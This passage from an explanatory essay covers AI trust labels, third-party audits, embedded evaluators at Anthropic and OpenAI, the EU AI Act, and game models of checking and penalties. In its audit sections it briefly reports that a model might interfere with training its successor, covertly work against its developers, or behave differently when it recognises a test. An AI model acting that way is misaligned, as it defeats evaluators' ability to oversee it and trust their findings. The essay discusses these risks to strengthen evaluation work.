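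None of these systems exists, so the label on MyJob did not depend on how well the software ranked applicants. Participants would have reacted the same way if the label had belonged to software that chose applicants at random. The experiments therefore show that labels change how much people trust a system, but they cannot show whether that change is warranted.

The affective trust questionnaire included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being". Assessors can check many things about software, but not whether it cares about someone's well-being. If a label makes people agree with such statements, they are inferring more from it than any issuer could have checked.

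The label's effect was also about the same for a music recommender as for a system that decides who gets a job interview. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger effects when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. If so, an issuer could apply the same light check to both kinds of product, and its label would raise trust in the high-stakes one just as much.

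### Products without a label

Labels can also lower trust in products that don't have them. In the third experiment, people who had seen a label on one system gave an unlabelled system 0.30 points less cognitive trust than people who had seen no labels, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. Affective trust was 0.13 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

This spillover is useful if products without a label are worse. But a small vendor may have no label because the assessment costs too much or the issuer has a long waiting list. Buyers would then avoid good software, and large vendors would have an interest in keeping certification expensive.

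The effect may be weaker outside the experiment, because vendors don't usually advertise that they lack a certificate. A manager comparing two websites might not notice that one has no seal.

### The issuer's reputation

Not every study finds that seals increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Information System Certification Effectiveness in Digital Environments* (Löbbers, 2021) reports that some studies of certificates on other digital systems found that they worked, while others found no effect or a negative one.

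The issuer may explain part of the difference from the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues. In their third experiment, participants read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Such an issuer sounds highly respectable, whereas a real manager may see only a logo she doesn't recognise. People who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI in general, in which case a better-known issuer would not necessarily make a seal more effective.

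If reputation does matter this much, it can work against quality. A new issuer may have no influence on buyers even if its tests are strict, and a famous one could relax its checks for years before anyone noticed. Participants in the 2024 study most wanted verification but understood verification seals the least, so an issuer can't count on buyers to tell a thorough check from a superficial one.

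### Labels with several levels

A pass-or-fail label hides differences among the products that pass. Suppose the accuracy of hiring tools is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, and every tool above 70 per cent gets a label. A manager who picks a labelled tool at random will get one that is right 85 per cent of the time on average. If tools above 90 per cent get a higher grade, she can pick from those and expect 95 per cent. The higher grade also gives a vendor whose tool is at 85 per cent a reason to improve, which a single pass mark would not.

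People seem to pay attention to grades. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each level, and participants would pay more for a higher level. Text labels produced more trust than labels that looked like traffic lights, so Pfeuffer recommends text for increasing trust. But a better test of a label's design is how much more people trust good products than bad ones.

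A second study, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), used the traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. The 100 participants saw pictures of fictional products with invented brand names, some with an advertising slogan. Participants again trusted products with better ratings more, and the slogans made no difference. Those who knew more about AI, or trusted it more in general, tended to trust highly rated products more than other participants did, and poorly rated products less. This fits the evidence from Lee and See that people inclined to trust automation can be better at noticing its failures.

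Like de Almeida and colleagues' label, the levels in these studies were unrelated to real quality. Pfeuffer paired labels with products at random and deliberately set no thresholds. Still, the studies show that people can adjust their trust in a product based on its grade, which would help them if the grades were accurate.

In both studies, participants trusted products without a label about as much as products with an intermediate one. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme. Suppose the labels are green, yellow and red. Vendors who expect a red label will do better without one, so they won't apply. If the others do apply, every unlabelled product will be one that deserved red, but buyers will trust it about as much as one labelled yellow. A government could prevent this by making labels compulsory. Retailers could also mark unlabelled products as "not assessed", though nobody has shown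 that this would be enough.

### When a certified system fails

To find out whether trust in a certified system is warranted, researchers have to let people use systems of different quality. In a 2026 study by Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer, 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied both whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. The figures here come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

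Before using the system, participants trusted it more if it had a certificate (an average score of 3.53, against 3.19 without one). They also expected to be less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they used it, the system's reliability became the main influence on both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. But when a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, and that disappointment reduced trust. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where some of the researchers work, concludes that certificates raise expectations beyond what certification can guarantee.

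Experience outweighed the certificate, which is reassuring, but people can correct their trust only if they see the results. If a certified system wrongly rejects good applicants, a manager won't see the mistakes in her work, and the seal may influence her for as long as she uses the software. Someone who uses a certified medical app once, to decide whether to see a doctor, has no chance to learn from experience whether to trust it.

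OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice more often, mainly when the system was unreliable, and treats this as more appropriate reliance. It measured relative AI reliance, which leaves out cases where the system was wrong, so the measure would also rise if a certificate made people more willing to accept any advice. Suppose a manager and an unreliable system disagree about 50 applicants, and the system is right about 20 of them. If a certificate makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept the system's answer each time, she will on average correct two more mistakes and make three new ones, so her relative AI reliance will rise even though her decisions get worse overall.

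### When bad products seek seals

Products with a seal can be worse than products without one, although buyers naturally assume they are at least as good. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the others. The gap remained among complex commercial sites alone. BBBOnline, a rival issuer with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to certify better sites.

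TRUSTe's seal covered privacy, and a site can follow its privacy policy and still send spam, so the ratings measured something the seal didn't cover. But few visitors would have made that distinction, and those who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were worse off for it.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, so it is more likely to apply, and it will often succeed if the issuer checks too little. Adverse selection can happen even if the issuer turns away more bad applicants than good ones.

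Suppose there are 100 hiring tools on the market, 80 good and 20 bad. The issuer passes 95 per cent of the good tools that apply and half of the bad ones. In one case every vendor applies. In the other, all the vendors of bad tools apply but only 20 of the vendors of good ones do, because the rest are already well known.

| | Every vendor applies | Most good vendors stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools with the seal | 76 | 19 |
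| Bad tools with the seal | 10 | 10 |
| **Share of sealed tools that are good** | **88 per cent** | **66 per cent** |
| Good tools without the seal | 4 | 61 |
| Bad tools without the seal | 10 | 10 |
| **Share of unsealed tools that are good** | **29 per cent** | **86 per cent** |

The issuer is equally strict in both cases. The seal is a good guide when every vendor applies, but when most of the good vendors stay away, a manager would do better to choose a tool without the seal. For the seal to be useful in the second case, the issuer would have to pass no more than four of the 20 bad tools.

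### What issuers can do

Stricter checks are the obvious remedy, but they cost money, and raising the fee to cover them may drive away the reputable vendors who have least to gain from a seal. A deposit that applicants lose if they fail would fall mainly on the vendors of bad products. Suppose a seal is worth £30,000 to the vendor of a bad tool, an application costs £10,000 and half of such tools pass. The vendor makes an average profit of £5,000 by applying. Adding a £20,000 deposit turns that into an average loss of £5,000. The vendor of a good tool, with a 5 per cent chance of failing, loses only £1,000 on average from the deposit. This works only if the assessment is accurate, since otherwise good vendors would often lose their deposits too.

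An experiment on news headlines gives some support for making certification costly. Nichols (2024) let people certify headlines themselves when they shared them. When certifying came at a cost, people shared more true headlines and fewer false ones. When it was free, they also shared more true headlines, but without a matching fall in false ones. In a second experiment, 2,003 readers judged certified headlines to be more accurate whether they were true or false, so the label didn't help them recognise the false headlines that people still shared. Product certifiers should expect buyers to trust labels in the same way, so they have to catch bad products themselves.

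Issuers could also publish the names of products that fail. At present, a buyer who sees no seal can't tell whether the product failed or was never submitted, and a vendor whose product fails loses only the fee. Publishing failures would discourage weak applicants, though it might also deter good vendors who doubt the assessor's competence. Compulsory certification avoids the problem of who applies, but someone then has to assess every product on the market.

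A seal is also of little use if nobody rechecks the companies that carry it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, TRUSTe told the public that it recertified companies every year, but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case in 2014 for $200,000.

Regular checks matter more for AI because vendors change their models often. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises a 2026 study in which Sarah Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups wanted independent organisations to issue certificates and had little confidence in private companies. The lay users, who were generally more positive about certification, favoured a check every year, while the experts wanted one at each update. If a vendor updates its software every two weeks, an annual check covers one version in 26. Fully assessing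 all 26 would be very expensive, but an issuer could run a standard set of tests on each update and do a full assessment only once a year or when the results change.

The two groups also disagreed about how to stop vendors from faking a label. Lay users mostly wanted strict laws and penalties, while experts put more emphasis on technical safeguards such as cryptographic digital labels. A manager's browser could check that such a label is genuine and covers the version she is using. Penalties would still be necessary for vendors who cheat in the assessment, because their labels would be genuine.

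For AI that supports decisions, especially in medicine, the experts also wanted certifiers to assess how well the person and the system perform together, rather than the system alone. For hiring software, this would mean watching managers use it. The same rankings may lead to good or bad appointments, depending on whether managers also read the applications.

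## Independent audits and outside assessors

A personnel manager learns almost nothing when a vendor says its hiring software works, because vendors of bad software say the same. She learns more from an audit, provided that bad software is less likely than good software to pass. If 95 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a product is good by almost five. If 90 per cent of bad products pass instead, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, which makes the audit barely more informative than the vendor's claim.

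Outside assessors can reveal uncertainty that a company leaves out of its public reports. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two times but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned of this because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement accurately reflected its best estimate,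 but readers would have wanted to know about the doubt.

### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with a claim specific enough to disprove, such as a stated limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. "Our software is fair" is too vague. A vendor that sets the scope can choose a claim that is sure to pass, such as one about data storage, and advertise the result as an audit of its AI.

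An audit can also cover too short a period. Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

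Assessors also differ in how much access they get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's own internal report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't discover that a figure in it is wrong. METR had much more evidence for a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

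The auditor then has to test the product itself. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, visited the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse eight times, always with notice. The company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud because its task was to check the quality system, and it did not inspect the business records or have the implants examined. An auditor of hiring software who only reads the vendor's test report and interviews its compliance officer could miss just as much. Running the software on job applications the vendor has never seen is safer, provided the test measures what it is supposed to.

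Nobody yet knows exactly what to test in the most advanced models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could show to be false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Auditors of these models therefore have to rely largely on judgement, without the kind of professionally agreed rules that financial auditors can apply.

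How the auditor states the findings matters too, because a bare verdict such as "passed" or "twice as fast" hides the uncertainty. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from one benchmark index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the analysts treated the data.

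An audit that the company can suppress is weaker evidence, even if the auditor is honest. If each audit has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a bad product, a vendor who commissions three independent audits and publishes only the favourable reports has a 66 per cent chance of having at least one to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They also disclosed the veto right, which helps readers judge the review, but readers can't tell how many other reviews a company has blocked.

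Finally, someone has to act on the findings and check again. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The second covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR promised another version if the actual changes affected its opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every finding have a validity period, after which nobody should rely on it without a new review, and that auditors revisit it sooner if the system changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if it carries little weight when a company decides what to build.

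### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

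Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Even if every plant that the auditors reported was over the limit, 52 of the 93 plants in every hundred that got a clean report were too. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only slightly, from 59 to 56 per cent at best.

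For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and outlets, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

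The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the threat of a second measurement. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the risk from a new AI model. Hiring software is more like pollution in this respect, because a second team can run the same applications through the same version and compare results. A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat scheme by charging vendors a levy, assigning auditors to them at random and repeating one audit in ten.

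### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions where the company can't publish the underlying information. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

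A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

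The table compares the terms for three of these assessments. The terms for Apollo Research come from its own statements, including *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | "Employee-like" | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
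| **Redaction** | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Limits on publishing** | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
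| **What the assessor may reveal about the limits** | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the redacted material | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's protocols also allow for "responsible disclosure periods", so the company can ask an assessor to delay publication. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which is outside the company's management, will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

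Mowshowitz points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. These terms fall short of that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because Apollo Research's case for embedding assessors rests partly on the harm a model could do before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model during its six weeks but can tell the public only about released ones. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, does plan to report on internal use.

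Anthropic's arrangement, however, lets assessors see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't test those interpretations themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

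People disagree about how far METR deserves that trust. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models. METR says that donations fund its work and that its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either. So neither assessor has the Gujarat auditors' most obvious reason to please the firm, which was that the firm paid them, but Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their assessors.

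Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and Bot Mutiny's figures give this some support: the assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The most important objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

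METR's November reports are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR disclosed the redactions and published its view that a warning threshold might have been crossed, but both were fairly mild embarrassments for Anthropic. Independence would matter most if METR found something that could stop a product launch, and nobody knows what METR or Anthropic would do then.

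### Assessment under the EU AI Act

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. In the EU, the law requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements, before its provider puts it on the market. The provider does the assessment itself for most such systems. For the others, the Act requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The dates below take into account the EU's postponement of the rules in 2026.

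| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions, if the provider has fully applied official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
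| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

A vendor of hiring software will therefore examine its own quality-management system and technical documents and declare that they meet the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment if it changes the software substantially. Providers of some listed systems can avoid this duty by arguing that their systems pose little risk, but the vendor can't, because that exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people.

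The Act limits outside assessment because product certifiers had little experience with AI, which was a reasonable concern. If every recruitment tool had needed assessment by a notified body in 2024, vendors would have faced either a long queue or a superficial check. The official standards that assessors would apply were also so late that they became one reason for the postponement. National authorities can also demand a vendor's documents and, if those are not enough, test the system. A vendor who signs a false declaration therefore takes some risk, depending on how often the authorities check.

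Self-assessment nonetheless provides little more assurance than the vendor's word. Even the Gujarat auditors, who could have lost their licences for lying, failed to report most violations. Sending every system to a notified body would not solve the problem by itself, because providers choose and pay these bodies. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it approved the French implants. The authorities might make better use of limited expertise by picking a few hiring tools at random each year, testing them thoroughly and publishing the results.

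Different rules cover the general-purpose models that many products run on. The EU's AI Office can evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers who refuse access. Under the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, developers should also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

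### Plans in Britain and the United States

The British government has concentrated on the quality of the auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, counted over 500 firms that sold AI assurance, a term that covers audits, tests and similar checks. Buyers cannot easily tell which firms are competent. The department planned to bring together experts and professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information vendors should share. Professional certification or registration might follow. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

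Starting with auditors' qualifications makes sense while the technical standards are unfinished, because a competent auditor can do more with a vague standard than an incompetent one can with a precise standard. But qualifications don't remove a conflict of interest. The Arthur Andersen accountants who audited the energy company Enron were fully qualified, but in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, their firm earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from other work for it. The British plan also doesn't require vendors to be audited, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to ask for an audit.

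One way to give evaluators legal authority is to license private ones. SB 813, a bill that the Californian senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits in return. Private bodies can pay specialists more than a government can and update their tests faster. However, developers may choose the most lenient body. The state could revoke the licence of a body whose certified models went on to cause harm, but that would be too late to prevent a rare disaster. Assigning evaluators to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would keep developers from choosing a lenient one.

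Alternatively, the government could evaluate models itself. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's goodwill for access or income, and they can use classified knowledge, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. However, they have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and a slow or understaffed programme would either delay useful products or approve models without testing them properly. Politicians might also press officials to favour or punish a particular company. Publishing the test methods and the reasons for each decision would make that harder, though evaluators would have to keep some tests secret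 so that developers couldn't train on them.

### When the proof is sound but the question is wrong

Some computer scientists hope to rely less on the auditor's judgement. They are developing cryptographic and statistical methods that let a developer prove a specific claim about a model without revealing the model. Such a proof would avoid the conflict between giving auditors access and protecting trade secrets, which led to the redactions at Anthropic.

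Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that these methods can undermine accountability. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into one that a computer can check, and they share assumptions that nobody has properly examined. According to the paper, the resulting fallacies leave loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit, while everyone else places misguided trust in the process.

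Suppose a vendor's hiring software judged 90 per cent of the applicants in an agreed test correctly, and the vendor proves that the same version produced every ranking a customer received. Even if the proof is perfect, the test applicants may have been nothing like the customer's, or the vendor may have trained the software on the test data. The proof also doesn't show whether the software treats men and women equally. If regulators reward vendors for what they can prove, vendors will spend their money on proofs, and audits may stop covering questions that can't be settled by proof. Something similar may already have happened in research, where far more of the conference papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed dealt with transparency than with safety.

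A proof can be useful without answering every question. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes standard, machine-readable records of AI risks, separates the integrity of a record from its truthfulness. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the record, but only outside checks can show that it was true when it was made. Without those checks, the paper concedes, such records could become "compliance theater". Cryptography still preserves exactly what the developer stated, so others can later hold the developer to account and prove that a claim was false rather than just dispute it.

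A customer who uses a model over the internet can't normally tell whether it is the one the auditor examined or a cheaper substitute. Cryptographic proofs can also close this gap in ordinary audits, but full proofs can take minutes for a single answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts the time to milliseconds by checking only samples of the model's internal calculations. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, the method detected several natural ways of cheating. A determined vendor might find others that it misses, and Paris and colleagues worry about this kind of loophole.

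The reply works if someone has first chosen the right questions and examined the software properly. The proof can then show that the customer is getting the version that passed. If the audit covered only data storage, the proof can still show that the customer is getting the audited version, but not that anyone checked the rest of the software.

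## Penalties, liability and the cost of checking

An audit can prove that hiring software turns away good applicants, but the vendor also needs a reason to fix it. Suppose the vendor has 200 customers who each pay £10,000 a year, and five of them leave after reading the audit. The vendor loses £50,000 a year, but the fix would cost £400,000 a year, so it does nothing. The other customers may stay because switching is a nuisance, or because the fault mainly hurts applicants, who don't choose the software.

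In a letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups also argued for binding federal standards for the most advanced models. They wrote that voluntary agreements had made the companies' work more visible, but that transparency would keep falling short without such standards. Fines and lawsuits can make an unsafe product cost its developer more than a safe one. How large they need to be depends partly on how often users check what they are getting.

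### Trust as checking less

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring. They object that measuring trust by how much people cooperate, as game theorists often have, confuses trust with one of its results. In their model, a trusting player begins by checking a partner's behaviour every time. Once the partner has behaved well often enough, the player checks only occasionally, but goes back to constant checking after catching a lapse. Checking less saves time and effort but risks exploitation.

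Under this definition, trust is a behaviour, so an observer can measure it. If a manager used to reread every rejected application and now rereads one in four, she trusts the software more, even if she would say otherwise in a questionnaire or has cut down only because she is overworked.

### The developer's choice

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) build this definition into a game between users and developers of AI. A user and a developer interact over a number of rounds, which might be the months of a subscription. The developer offers the same system throughout, either safe or unsafe. The user follows one of five strategies, shown here with the numbers from the paper's simulations.

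| User's strategy | When the user adopts the system | When the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Every round | Never |
| Never adopt | Never | Never |
| Tit for tat | In the first round, and then whenever the previous round was safe | Every round |
| Trust after good behaviour | As in tit for tat, but without conditions after three safe rounds in a row | Every round at first, then about one round in four |
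| Distrust after bad behaviour | As in tit for tat, but not at all after three unsafe rounds in a row | Every round at first, then about one round in four |

Let *b* be what the developer gains from each round in which the user adopts the system, *c* the extra cost per round of making it safe, and *v* the penalty per round of use for an unsafe system. A safe developer earns *b* − *c* per round from anyone who adopts. An unsafe developer earns *b* − *v* from a user who never checks. Facing such users, safety pays only if

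*b* − *c* > *b* − *v*, which means *v* > *c*

The gain from adoption cancels out because these users stay either way. A user who always checks will leave an unsafe developer after one round. The developer then earns *b* − *v* once in *r* rounds, and safety pays if

*b* − *c* > (*b* − *v*) ÷ *r*

With the invented values *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and *r* = 10, the developer's average earnings per round are as follows.

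| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| **Users never check** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| **Users always check and leave after a failure** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3.5 ÷ 10 = 0.35 |

The penalty is only half the cost of safety, so it doesn't deter a developer whose users never check. When users do check, a developer earns much more by being safe, because an unsafe one loses nine rounds of business. But if the user buys only once, checking afterwards comes too late, and the unsafe developer again earns 3.5.

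The penalty in the game is an average across all unsafe developers, whether or not they are caught. If the authorities catch one in 20, the fine has to be more than 20 times what a developer saves by cutting corners, unless users check for themselves.

### Why safety erodes

Most developers have some customers who check and some who don't. With the same values, if a share *k* of customers check, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 − 3.15*k* per round on average. This falls below the safe developer's 3 once *k* is above about 16 per cent, so a fairly small minority of customers who check can protect everyone else.

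When all developers are safe, users who check are worse off than users who don't. Suppose a safe system is worth 4 per round to a user and each check reduces that by 0.5. A user who always checks gets 3.5, one who never checks gets 4, and one who trusts after three good rounds gets about 3.76. In the main version of the game, people tend to copy whoever is doing better, so checking becomes rarer. Once fewer than 16 per cent of users check, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones, and other developers copy them.

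Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes.

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers offer unsafe systems and nobody adopts them | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Developers offer unsafe systems and everyone adopts them | Unsafe systems still do users more good than harm, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Developers offer safe systems and everyone adopts them | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

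Only the last of these outcomes is desirable. A high penalty keeps a market in that state once it is reached, but may not be enough to bring it about. If nobody uses AI, a developer who makes a safe system pays for the safety and gets no customers, while a developer who makes an unsafe one pays no penalty. The researchers conclude that the good outcome requires penalties above the cost of safety and a cost of checking low enough for users to check at least occasionally. Published test results can lower that cost, and an auditor can check on behalf of many users.

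In one set of their simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, and the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When checking cost very little, developers soon all offered safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of the value of a safe system, the market swung between safe and unsafe systems. When it cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

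Safety was more robust in simulations where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. They kept trying different strategies, so a few users were always checking. When they experimented one time in ten, 56 per cent of developers offered safe systems even though a check cost 2. This suggests that a market with varied habits is safer than one where everyone has settled on trusting.

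### Assumptions that matter

In the game, a check always reveals an unsafe system, but real checks often don't, especially in hiring, where a manager seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done. If each check in the worked example caught an unsafe system only one time in five, about 26 per cent of users would have to check to make safety the more profitable choice, up from 16 per cent. If it caught one only one time in 20, 72 per cent would have to check. Making checks cheap is therefore a poor substitute for a penalty if the checks miss most faults.

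Developers in Bashir and colleagues' game also can't change their behaviour partway through. A real vendor could win customers' trust with a good product and then save money on the updates. With such a vendor, a long good record is less reassuring than the game implies. Perret and colleagues include a player who cooperates until the partner stops checking closely and then cheats, so this behaviour is easy to model.

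In the game, the user who chooses the software also bears the harm, but with hiring software, the manager chooses and applicants bear much of the harm. She may find a mediocre tool worth having if it saves her a week of reading, and she has little reason to leave a vendor whose mistakes she never sees. This makes the second outcome, in which unsafe software is widely used, likely unless penalties exceed the cost of safety.

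Finally, safety is all or nothing in the game. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety as a matter of degree and adds a supply chain. A provider sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because its work benefits every firm and it can't recover the whole benefit in fees. Minimum standards for either the provider or the firms raise spending on safety. Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

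### The regulator's incentives

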